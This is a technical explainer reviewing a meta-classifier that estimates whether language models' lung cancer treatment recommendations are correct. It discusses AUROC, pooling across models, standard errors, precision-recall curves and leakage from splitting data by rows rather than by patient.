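The other four benchmarks use real notes and take the models' own answers as labels. Two accept a model's answer as the label if agreement among its runs, measured either by treatment or by path overlap, meets a threshold of 0.9. The other two require at least two models to settle on the same answer. In all four, a mistake repeated across runs or models can become a label.

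The researchers tested the benchmarks by comparing the models' scores with their accuracy on the physicians' annotations. The benchmark of directly written notes had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the physicians' results and a typical error of 0.11. The version with structured records had a slightly higher correlation, 0.90, but an error of 0.43. Since the models' real accuracy averaged only 0.31, an error that large means the invented cases were much too easy. The best results for a benchmark with labels from the models' own answers were a correlation of 0.88 and an error of 0.08.

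The error is small enough for rough estimates of the models' accuracy. The rank correlations are weaker evidence, because there are only eight configurations and seven of them score nearly the same in the physicians' annotations.

### The five feature sets

Unell and colleagues trained the classifier on five combinations of these features:

| Feature set | Run agreement and path overlap | Proxy benchmark scores | Cross-model agreement |
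|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | No | No |
| Internal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aggregated | No | No | Yes |
| Base and aggregated | Yes | No | Yes |
| All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The classifier's feature table does not list model identity as an input. The benchmark scores partly substitute for it, because they can give each model approximately its own intercept, but not its own slope. The classifier therefore gives run agreement the same weight for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, even though agreement tracked accuracy closely for GPT-4.1 and barely tracked it for DeepSeek-R1.

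The classifier is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty and C = 0.1. A smaller C means a stronger penalty, and 1 is a common default. A strong penalty is sensible here because there are about 300 correct outputs, from only 121 patients. The researchers also weighted the labels so that correct and wrong outputs count equally in total. Because 31% of outputs are correct, each correct one counts about 2.2 times as much as a wrong one. The weighting hardly changes the ranking of outputs, but it raises the predicted probabilities of correctness, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of them as calibrated.

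### How well the classifier ranked the recommendations

Unell and colleagues use AUROC because guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends ROC curves. These curves require a numerical score for each output. A language model's treatment recommendation does not come with one, so the meta-classifier provides it. The guidance concerns software that helps radiologists read images, so Unell and colleagues are extending it to treatment recommendations by analogy.

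The classifier's average AUROC on the 30% of the data held out for testing was 0.804 in the revised version of the paper. It was 0.800 in the first version and in Unell and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings. The difference is far too small to matter with so few patients.

The three feature sets that include cross-model agreement did best, even the one with no other features. A model's own consistency still ranked its outputs well above chance, but it added little when the classifier also used cross-model agreement. This fits the earlier finding by Hamidieh and colleagues that comparing a model with others can reveal mistakes it repeats. Cross-model agreement also takes more computation, because a hospital that wants a recommendation from one model has to run seven others on the same notes.

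The proxy benchmark scores added very little. Each score is constant for a given model, so it adds the same amount to the logit of each of that model's outputs and cannot change their order. If the reported AUROC is an average of AUROCs calculated separately for each model, as the paper's description suggests, the benchmark scores could affect it only indirectly, by changing the weights on the other features. The result is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks measure accuracy badly. Ranking outputs from different models together would have tested the scores more fairly.

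The AUROC ranged from 0.703 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.981 for Llama. Unell and colleagues consider Llama's figure inflated because the model was wrong so often that its correctness was easy to predict. But a low rate of correct answers does not by itself raise an AUROC. Llama probably got only the easiest patients right, where the other models agreed with it, while its many wrong answers matched no other model's. The figure also depends on very few correct answers, perhaps four if the test set contained 30% of the patients. If 0.804 is the unweighted average of the eight models, the other seven average about 0.78.

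The benefit of comparing answers across models is clearest for DeepSeek-R1. When the classifier used only DeepSeek-R1's own consistency and the benchmark scores, its AUROC on that model's outputs was 0.582, not much better than guessing. Adding cross-model agreement raised this to 0.703. Unell and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to models whose consistency is uninformative. That is partly fair, since the classifier did recover some information about DeepSeek-R1's errors. But given one correct and one wrong output, it still ranks the wrong one higher about three times in ten.

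Annotation errors also affect these figures. If 18% of the annotations are wrong at random, a measured AUROC of 0.80 would correspond to a true one of about 0.84. But the errors are probably not random, because physicians are likely to make more mistakes on difficult patients, on whom the models also disagree. Correct outputs would then be marked incorrect most often when their scores are low, which could cancel the underestimate or even make the classifier look better than it is.

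### Clustering without labels

Unell and colleagues also tried to separate correct from wrong outputs without training labels. They used k-means clustering, which groups outputs with similar features. It starts with a centre for each group, assigns every output to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. With agreement features and two groups, one group will contain outputs with high agreement and the other those with low agreement. The user then assumes that the high-agreement outputs are correct.

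The clustering reached an F1 score of 0.666, compared with 0.702 for the classifier trained on labels. F1 combines precision, the share of outputs called correct that really are correct, with recall, the share of all correct outputs that the method finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, for example, give an F1 of 0.67. This definition treats correct outputs as the class of interest, but a researcher can equally calculate F1 for wrong outputs. The paper does not name the class, and the choice matters a great deal when only 31% of outputs are correct:

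| Trivial rule | F1 for correct outputs | F1 for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Call every output correct | 0.48 | 0 |
| Call every output wrong | 0 | 0.82 |

The reported scores seem more likely to refer to correct outputs than to wrong ones, because the researchers describe the task as finding accurate predictions. In that case, both methods clearly beat the trivial rules. If the scores refer to wrong outputs, both methods do worse than rejecting everything. The scores could also be averages over the two classes. The trivial rules would score at most 0.41 on an unweighted average.

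Labels improved the score by only 0.036 on either reading. That is encouraging for a hospital with no annotated cases, but clustering gives it only two groups. Someone still has to annotate some cases to find out what share of the high-agreement group is right. The assumption that the high-agreement group is the correct one would also be much riskier for a model like DeepSeek-R1 on its own.

### Where the models' runs diverge

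The same ten runs can also help developers find the parts of the guideline that a model tends to get wrong. Unell and colleagues compared the points where a model's runs most often differed from each other with the points where its answers differed from the physicians' annotations. The five most common differences between runs covered 40.42% of all the models' errors. Most of the discrepancies concerned tumour staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread, and whether the patient's care complied with the guideline.

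A developer could use such a list without any annotations, for instance to write clearer instructions about staging. But the list identifies types of errors, not individual patients, so a doctor can't use it to decide which recommendation to distrust. The 40.42% is also hard to judge without a comparison. Every patient needs a stage, so a list of the five most frequently used decision points might cover many of the errors too. The list misses the remaining 60% of errors, including any that a model made consistently.

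Later work has looked for ways to avoid having the language model do the staging. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests a system called MedDEx, in which fixed rules carry out the guideline's steps. One of its test sets, LungCURE, has 1,000 lung cancer cases in Chinese and English and tests treatment planning both with and without the correct stage provided. Researchers can compare the two tasks to see how many wrong treatments result from wrong staging, which they cannot do with the earlier study's 121 patients.

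### Related tests in 2026

No replication of the meta-classifier seems to have appeared by December 2026. Unell and colleagues published their code, but the licence for the patient notes does not allow them to share the notes. Other teams would therefore have to collect and annotate data from new patients.

The closest later study tested models on the guideline task but did not test the classifier. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, eight of them from December 2025 or later, 1,586 questions generated from NCCN guidelines for many cancers. About 84% of the questions required the model to request more information before acting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers to those questions. Each question concerns a single decision point, so a model does not have to trace a whole path, but the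 models still answered only 15.8% to 37.2% correctly, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. Low accuracy on guideline tasks is therefore not specific to the 2025 models, although the scores aren't directly comparable.

For 35.7% of the questions, none of the nine models gave a correct answer. Even a perfect meta-classifier choosing among their answers would therefore only raise accuracy from 37% to 64%, and on the remaining questions it could at best reject every answer. The hardest questions required the model to move to another section of the guideline, and 77% of these received no correct answer from any model. The figure was 22% for questions that required choosing between treatment options at one point in the guideline.

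Errors in the reference answers do not seem to explain these failures. Two oncologists reviewed 80 of the unsolved items, and both considered the reference answer wrong in only two. The study does not establish whether the models gave the same wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how often two models received the same verdict, such as "correct" or "partial", which reached 80% for one pair. Two models can receive the same verdict for different answers, so this figure does not measure cross-model agreement on the unsolved questions. The models also answered at a temperature of 0, so there are no repeated runs from which to estimate run agreement.

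A smaller comparison does include repeated runs. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) gave models the cases of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, four times each. Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent, with 87.1% agreement between pairs of runs, and matched the hospital's team of specialists for 67.3% of patients. GPT-4o had 67.8% agreement between runs but matched the specialists for 72.9% of patients. That difference of six patients may be chance, but the results again give no reason to trust one model over another because it is more consistent. The match rates are about twice those in the lung cancer study, probably because the recommendations were broad categories such as surgery or chemotherapy.

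## Measuring how well correct outputs are ranked above wrong ones

Unell and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.804 for the lung cancer classifier. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, a researcher picks a threshold, accepts every output that scores at or above it, and records the shares of correct and of wrong outputs accepted. Each distinct score, used as a threshold, gives one point on the curve.

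Take the six outputs from the earlier example again. The correct ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the wrong ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2:

| Lowest score accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The curve plots the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis against the share of wrong outputs on the horizontal axis. Each wrong output takes up a third of the width, and the curve's average height over that third is the share of correct outputs ranked above it, with ties counted as half. The three heights are 1/2, 2/3 and 1, and their average is 0.72, the same value that counting pairs gave.

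Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who rate scans on a scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The equivalence holds for any distribution of scores, but a coarse scale lowers the area slightly. In their example of 109 brain scans with five possible ratings, joining the points on the ROC curve with straight lines gave an area of 0.893, while fitting a smooth curve gave 0.911. Run agreement from ten runs is similarly coarse, since it can take at most ten values.

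The curve does not depend on the base rate, because each axis shows a share of only one class. If every wrong output in the example appeared ten times, the AUROC would still be 0.72. But with a threshold of 0.7, the share of accepted outputs that are correct would fall from two in three to two in twelve. A hospital therefore can't learn from the AUROC how many of the recommendations it accepts will be right. Hanley and McNeil wanted to measure how well a method discriminates without the result depending on the mix of patients or how serious each kind of error is.

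### Pooling outputs from several models

A classifier can reach a high AUROC without distinguishing any model's correct outputs from its wrong ones. Suppose two models answer 100 cases each. Model A is right on 80 and model B on 10. The classifier gives each output its model's average accuracy, so all of A's outputs score 0.8 and all of B's score 0.1. There are 90 correct and 110 wrong outputs, which make 9,900 pairs:

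| | 20 wrong outputs from A | 90 wrong outputs from B |
|---|---|---|
| **80 correct outputs from A** | 1,600 ties | 7,200 in the right order |
| **10 correct outputs from B** | 200 in the wrong order | 900 ties |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (7,200 + 1,250)/9,900, or 0.85. Within each model, the AUROC is 0.5 because all the pairs are ties. The classifier therefore would not help a hospital that uses only model A decide which recommendations to check.

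*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general relation for attempts grouped by question, and it applies equally to outputs grouped by model:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

λ is the share of pairs in which both outputs come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.25, the AUROC within models is 0.5, and the AUROC between models is 0.97.

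Pooling can even reverse the order of two classifiers. A second classifier that doesn't use the model's identity might rank a correct output above a wrong one 70% of the time, both within and between the models. Its pooled AUROC of 0.70 is lower than that of the classifier based only on the models' accuracies, even though only the second classifier ranks a single model's outputs better than chance. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling question sets of different difficulty can cause such reversals, and compares them to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The paper gives pooled results for its four sets but does not use them as its main result.

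In the lung cancer study, pooling would matter much less. Seven of the eight model configurations matched the oncologists for about 34% of patients, and Llama did so for 11%. A classifier that used only whether an output came from Llama would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.56. Scoring each output by its model's exact accuracy would raise that to 0.58. Differences in accuracy between the models therefore couldn't explain an AUROC of 0.80, even if the researchers had pooled the outputs.

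Papers should report both the pooled AUROC and the AUROC for each model. The pooled value is useful to someone reviewing a mix of outputs from many models, and the separate values to someone using only one of them. For the Pinocchio classifier, Hayes and colleagues report a pooled AUROC of 0.863 and values between 0.835 and 0.886 for the seven models it was trained on, so pooling the models did not inflate the result. Pooling the benchmarks did inflate it, as the lower average AUROC within single benchmarks showed. Groups need separate figures when their base rates are very different, whether they are models, benchmarks or hospitals.

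### What a classifier could achieve from difficulty alone

Differences between questions can affect a pooled AUROC just as differences between models can, because some questions are easier than others for every model. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measures this effect for signals computed from a model's token scores. One signal had a pooled AUROC of 0.799. It ranked the correct answer above the wrong one 80.1% of the time when the two answered different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they answered the same question. The pooled figure barely reflects this weakness because, on average, 99% of the pairs compared different questions. Pairs from different questions were easier to rank in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and signal.

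The lung cancer results have the same limitation. In an AUROC calculated for one model, every pair compares two different patients, because the model gives only one final recommendation per patient. A score could therefore do well by measuring only how hard each patient's case is. Pooling the models would barely help, because with 36 test patients and eight outputs each, at most 3% of the pairs would compare two recommendations for the same patient.

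A suitable baseline would give all eight outputs for a patient the same score, such as the average run agreement across the models. None of the study's five feature sets does this. If the baseline also reached about 0.80, the classifier would have learned which patients are hard, but little about which recommendations are wrong. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* recommends this kind of comparison whenever there is only one attempt per question.

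Knowing that a case is hard helps a hospital decide whether to trust one model's recommendation, but it doesn't help the hospital choose among eight conflicting recommendations for one patient, because the difficulty is the same for all eight. The relevant figure for that choice is the AUROC calculated among recommendations for the same patient. Hayes and colleagues measured a similar figure, 0.726, within questions on which their models disagreed.

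### Standard errors and resampling by patient

With few test cases, an AUROC can be far from its true value by chance. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With A for the AUROC, n_c for the number of correct outputs and n_w for the number of wrong ones, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_c-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_w-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_c\,n_w}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

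Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen correct outputs both rank above a randomly chosen wrong one, and Q₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output ranks above two randomly chosen wrong ones. The simple formulas for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave nearly the same standard errors.

If 30% of the lung cancer patients were in the test set, a typical model had about 12 correct and 24 wrong outputs there. At an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so the standard error is

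$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 11 \times 0.0267 + 23 \times 0.0711}{12 \times 24}} = 0.085$$

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 0.63 to 0.97. It is wide because the 288 pairs reuse the same 36 outputs, so the pairs contain only as much information as 22 independent ones. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would require about 280 test patients.

These errors are large compared with most of the differences between the models. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC of 0.703 was the lowest, but its standard error is about 0.10, so the study does not establish that the classifier works worse for DeepSeek-R1 than for the others. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 176 cases of each class per curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90.

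That calculation assumes separate cases for each curve. Two classifiers tested on the same patients tend to do well or badly together, so the difference between them is less uncertain. Hanley and McNeil's sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), takes this into account. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of their difference is

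$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

If two estimates each have a standard error of 0.085, the standard error of their difference is 0.12 if they are independent but 0.05 if their correlation is 0.8. Comparing two feature sets on the same 36 patients is therefore more informative than you would expect from their separate intervals.

The formula requires independent outputs, which the eight outputs for one patient are not. For a pooled AUROC or an average over models, a researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples patients:

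1. Draw 36 patients at random from the 36 test patients, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each patient drawn, include all eight outputs with their scores and labels.
3. Calculate the AUROC of this new set.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling single rows instead would treat the 288 outputs as 288 separate patients. The formula has the same problem if it is given all 288 rows, and returns a standard error of 0.03 for a pooled AUROC of 0.80. If all eight models were always right or wrong on the same patients, with the same scores, the true standard error would be close to 0.085. The real value is between the two, and only resampling by patient can estimate it. Either way, the interval includes variation from the choice of test patients but not training patients, and it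 assumes that no patient was in both sets.

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) shows how much the width of a confidence interval can depend on what is resampled. The study measured how well quiz results on book passages predict whether a model was trained on the book. The intervals were very wide when the researchers averaged each book's results and resampled books, and much narrower when they resampled paragraphs. They concluded that more books would help, since more paragraphs from the same books would not increase the number of books sampled.

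The same issue probably affects Pinocchio slightly. Hayes and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.847 to 0.879 from 2,000 resamples. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives the same interval for 1,953 independent answers, which suggests they resampled answers rather than questions. Several models answered the same questions, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

### Llama's AUROC of 0.981

Unell and colleagues attribute Llama's high AUROC of 0.981 to its low accuracy. A rule that calls all of Llama's recommendations wrong would be right 89% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it gives every recommendation the same score. Low accuracy could inflate an AUROC pooled across models, because Llama's many wrong outputs would rank below the other models' correct ones, but the 0.981 is for Llama alone.

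Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found that more accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs, although other work has found the opposite. They tested 14 models, scored each answer by the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and calculated a separate AUROC for each combination of model, dataset and prompt. Falcon 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.518, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% correctly and had an average of 0.855. Across the models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83.

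That correlation may not carry over to treatment recommendations. Lucky guesses limit a weak model's AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but they are rare with 48 possible treatments. Pinocchio's AUROC neither rises nor falls steadily with benchmark difficulty. It averaged 0.724 on the easiest benchmarks, 0.909 on those of medium difficulty and 0.840 on the hardest. On the two benchmarks with the lowest accuracy, its AUROC was 0.766 (at 17% accuracy) and 0.557 (at 19%).

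The bigger problem with Llama's AUROC of 0.981 is that it is based on only about four correct outputs. With 32 wrong ones, they make 128 pairs, so only two or three pairs were in the wrong order. If one of the four correct outputs had ranked in the middle of the wrong ones, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.875.

The usual interval is unsuitable here because it extends above 1, the highest possible AUROC. At 0.981, the formula gives a standard error of 0.05 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.08. Hanley and McNeil warn that estimates near 1 are skewed towards 0.5 and need an asymmetric interval. In a bootstrap, about one resample in 70 would contain none of the four patients and therefore have no AUROC, and the rest would only reuse the same four successes. A more useful approach is to consider which true values could have produced the result. If the true AUROC were 0.90, the standard error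 would be 0.11, so an estimate of 0.981 would not be surprising.

Llama's correct outputs may still be unusually easy to recognise. Unell and colleagues could check this by splitting the patients into several groups and testing on each group in turn, with a classifier trained on the others. The tests would then include about 14 correct outputs from Llama instead of four.

Leaving Llama out would lower the average AUROC from 0.804 to about 0.78, if all eight models count equally. The change is small compared with the standard errors, but the lower figure is a better guide for a hospital that would never deploy a model with Llama's 11% accuracy.

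### Precision-recall curves

When few outputs are correct, researchers often prefer a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average of the precision values at each correct output's position in the ranking. A random ranking has an AUPRC close to the base rate, which is 0.31 for all the lung cancer outputs and 0.11 for Llama's. An AUPRC of 0.50 would therefore be a modest improvement over a random ranking for the full set but a large one for Llama's outputs.

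Two rankings with the same AUROC can have very different AUPRCs. Take four correct and 32 wrong outputs again:

| Positions of the correct outputs | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 20 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 0.875 | 0.37 |

Both rankings put 16 of the 128 pairs in the wrong order. A doctor who accepted only the top three recommendations would get three correct ones from the first ranking and none from the second.

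McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the difference between the two measures. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen correct output, F(t) the share of wrong outputs that score above t, and C(t) the coverage at that threshold, meaning the share of all outputs accepted. With π for the base rate,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{C(t)}\right]$$

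Coverage is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives mistakes there more weight. Correcting the order of a neighbouring pair raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more if the pair is near the top.

The choice between the AUROC and the AUPRC should therefore depend on which mistakes do more harm. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the AUPRC is the better measure when one class is rare, 167 of them without a citation, and they prove that the claim is not true in general. They recommend the AUROC for comparing methods when nobody has yet decided how to use the scores, and the AUPRC when accepting a wrong output is much worse than missing a correct one. The second situation resembles that of a hospital that would act on only the few highest-scoring recommendations and have doctors handle the rest.

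They also prove, under restrictive assumptions, that maximising the AUPRC favours groups in which the positive class is more common. In tests on four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where they differed more. If the groups are language models, a developer who selects a classifier by its pooled AUPRC may get one that ranks the more accurate models' outputs well but the other models' outputs poorly. Reporting results for each model separately would reveal this.

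The AUPRC is also less stable than the AUROC in small samples. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that measured precision-recall curves are imprecise when cases are few and one class is rare. In the first ranking above, moving one wrong output to the top, so that the correct ones are in positions 2, 3, 4 and 20, lowers the AUPRC from 0.80 to 0.53 but the AUROC only from 0.875 to 0.85. With four correct outputs, the chance placement of a single output can decide which of two classifiers has the higher AUPRC.

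As with F1, a paper that reports an AUPRC has to say which class it treats as positive. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores changes the AUPRC but not the AUROC. For the lung cancer outputs, a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.69 for finding wrong recommendations. Hayes and colleagues specify that their AUPRC is for detecting wrong answers. Pinocchio scored 0.867, compared with 0.576 for stated confidence, on a test set where just under half the answers were wrong.

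## Splitting the data by patient and by model

Unell and colleagues measured the lung cancer classifier's average AUROC of about 0.80 on rows they kept out of training. How well that figure predicts performance in a hospital depends on which rows they kept out. Each row pairs one of 121 patients with one of eight language models, for a total of 968 rows.

Take a smaller grid of six patients and four models. A developer wants to know how the classifier will do on new patients, represented by patients 5 and 6, and on a new model, represented by model D:

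| | Models A, B and C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients 1 to 4** | 12 cells | 4 cells |
| **Patients 5 and 6** | 6 cells | 2 cells |

The developer can divide these 24 cells in four ways:

| Test | Training cells | Test cells | How well the classifier works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Any 17 | The other 7 | Known patients, known models |
| Held-out patients | Patients 1 to 4, all models (16) | Patients 5 and 6, all models (8) | New patients, known models |
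| Held-out model | All patients, models A to C (18) | All patients, model D (6) | Known patients, new model |
| Both held out | Patients 1 to 4, models A to C (12) | Patients 5 and 6, model D (2) | New patients, new model |

Holding out a pair of patients and a model leaves ten cells unused, because each shares a patient or the model with the test cells. The developer can use them by repeating the test for each combination of patient pair and model, so that every cell is a test cell once.

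A random split is the easiest to set up, but it represents a situation that rarely arises. Once an oncologist has annotated a patient, the hospital can compare any model's answer with that annotation and doesn't need a classifier. The same is true when a new model is tested on patients who are already annotated. A hospital that keeps its language models needs the test with held-out patients, and one that switches to a new model needs the test with both patients and models held out.

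Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the rule that test data must be new to the classifier in the same ways as the data it will be used on. By their way of counting, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the classifier is meant for new people, and the 968 lung cancer rows are only 121. Repeating a random split many times only gives a more stable estimate of the wrong quantity.

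### Leakage between rows of the same patient

Leakage occurs when information about the test labels reaches the classifier during training. A random split causes it by putting rows from the same patient in both the training and test sets. These rows resemble each other because all eight models read the same notes, and a case that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. Rows from the same patient are even more alike when the models give the same answer. If five of the eight models recommend chemotherapy for a patient, their rows have the same cross-model agreement and the same label, because the recommendation is either right or wrong for all five.

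For each row in the test data, the same patient has seven other rows. A random 70/30 split puts about five of those seven in the training data on average, and the chance that it puts none there is about one in 5,000.

Some classifiers can exploit these near-copies. For example, the method of Mbacke and colleagues looks up a model's record on similar past questions. If a developer adapted it to search the rows of all eight models, the most similar past cases for a test row would be the same patient's other rows. If three of those rows contained chemotherapy recommendations labeled 1, the classifier could give a fourth chemotherapy row a high score without having learned anything about which recommendations tend to be wrong, and it could not do this for a new patient. Mbacke and colleagues kept their reference questions separate from the questions they scored, so their results don't have this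 problem.

A classifier trained on the notes, or on an embedding of them, can memorise patients in a similar way. Pinocchio, for example, takes full questions and answers as input, so testing it on new questions, as Hayes and colleagues did, is important. A random forest with many features can also identify a patient from an unusual combination of values.

A logistic regression with three weights can memorise little of its training data. Even if every test row were an exact copy of a training row, its test AUROC would only rise to its training AUROC. With 85 training patients, the training AUROC is probably at most a few hundredths higher than the AUROC on new patients.

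### Measured differences

Medical researchers call a random split of rows record-wise and a split by person subject-wise. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared the two on smartphone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. A random forest classified the activity from 561 features of each 2.56-second recording. With record-wise splits, it was wrong about 2% of the time, even with data from only two people. With subject-wise splits, it was wrong 27% of the time with two people and 7% to 9% with all 30. Everyone did all six activities, so leakage can be serious even when a person's rows have different labels and the classifier cannot succeed just by learning one label per person.

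Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy people, and compared both estimates with the error on newly generated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was much too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise.

In a review of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, 28 used record-wise splits. The median reported error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones, but the papers studied different problems, so the type of split may not explain the whole difference.

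*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains two reviewers' responses to the study and a reply. Max Little argued that people's data can differ so much that leaving a person out removes a pattern the classifier needs, which makes the classifier look worse than it is. He added that splitting by person does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease with either split. Little suggested trying both splits and investigating any unexpected gap. Gaël Varoquaux replied that the intended use should determine the split in clinical applications. Saeb and colleagues added that with record-wise testing on a small sample, a classifier could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

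For a meta-classifier, Varoquaux's argument is stronger. New patients will also bring patterns missing from the training data, so a test should include such patterns. Running both splits, as Little suggests, is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra work and shows whether the classifier is recognising patients.

Several later studies allow a comparison of AUROCs. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) tried to detect Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) covers detecting depression from segments of brain recordings.

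Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, had GPT-4o rate six qualities, such as clarity and urgency, of 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during 32 operations. They then used a random forest to predict from these ratings whether the trainee would change what they were doing, or acknowledge the remark aloud. The classifier predicts trainees' behaviour rather than a model's correctness, but it resembles a meta-classifier in having a few scores as features, many rows per group, and labels that vary within a group.

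| Study | Prediction | Random rows | Split by person or operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance* | Depression | 0.9996 | 0.939 |
| Datta and Miranda Soberanis | Parkinson's disease | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Trainee changes behaviour | 0.741 | 0.732 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Trainee acknowledges aloud | 0.692 | 0.694 |

In the depression study, every segment from a person has the same label, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the person. The researchers showed this by training a classifier only to tell the participants apart. When they replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis, the AUROC was 1.000.

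The Parkinson's result came from a regularized logistic regression with 22 features, so using a simple classifier does not guarantee protection from leakage. But the two tests also differed in class weighting and training set size, so leakage may not account for the whole drop. Both AUROCs are imprecise because only eight of the 32 people were healthy.

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024) compares detecting Alzheimer's disease, where each person has one label, with detecting seizures, where labels vary within a person. Random splits inflated performance on both tasks, but less on seizure detection. A meta-classifier's task is more like seizure detection, because some models may be right about a patient while others are wrong.

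The surgical results fit this pattern. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with ratings from two other language models, and keeping operations together never changed the AUROC by more than 0.012. The lung cancer classifier also uses only a few scores, so a random split would probably inflate its AUROC only slightly. But the inflation could be larger than in the surgical study, because eight answers to the same notes are more alike than different remarks from the same operation.

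### The wording of the lung cancer split

Unell and colleagues write that they "stratify train and test sets by models and patient IDs", with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. Stratifying by a variable normally means balancing it, so that both sides of the split have the same mix. Kocielnik and colleagues use the word in this sense when they compare "stratified" with "grouped" splits. But a reader could also take the sentence to mean that no patient, or no model, is on both sides. Elsewhere, the paper describes the AUROC as an average "on held-out models". The possible readings support very different conclusions:

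| Reading | Test rows | What the AUROC would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and models balanced | Two or three of each patient's eight rows | Performance on known patients and known models |
| Patients separated, models balanced | All rows of about 36 patients | Performance on new patients with these eight models |
| Models separated | All rows of two or three models | Performance on new models with known patients |
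| Both separated | Rows of about 36 patients from two or three models | Performance on new patients with new models |

Unell and colleagues probably use "held-out models" loosely to mean held-out outputs of the same eight models. Their paper includes an ROC curve for each of the eight, but a single 70/30 split by model would produce curves for only two or three. They could have held out each model in turn, but they describe only one split.

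That leaves the first two readings. Both put all eight models in the test set, so the curves are consistent with either. Unell and colleagues state that performance generalises across models and patients, but the claim about patients would be justified only if they separated the patients rather than balancing them. The splitting step in their released code would show which they did.

The answer probably has little effect on the AUROC, since the classifier is a strongly regularized logistic regression on a few features. It matters more for what the study can show about new models. Under either of the two likely readings, the study contains no test on an unfamiliar model.

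### Holding out a model together with its relatives

The researchers list only one version of GPT-5, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. If a developer held out GPT-5 at medium effort and trained the classifier on the other two settings, the classifier would be tested on a model that was already in its training data. All three settings should therefore be on the same side of the split.

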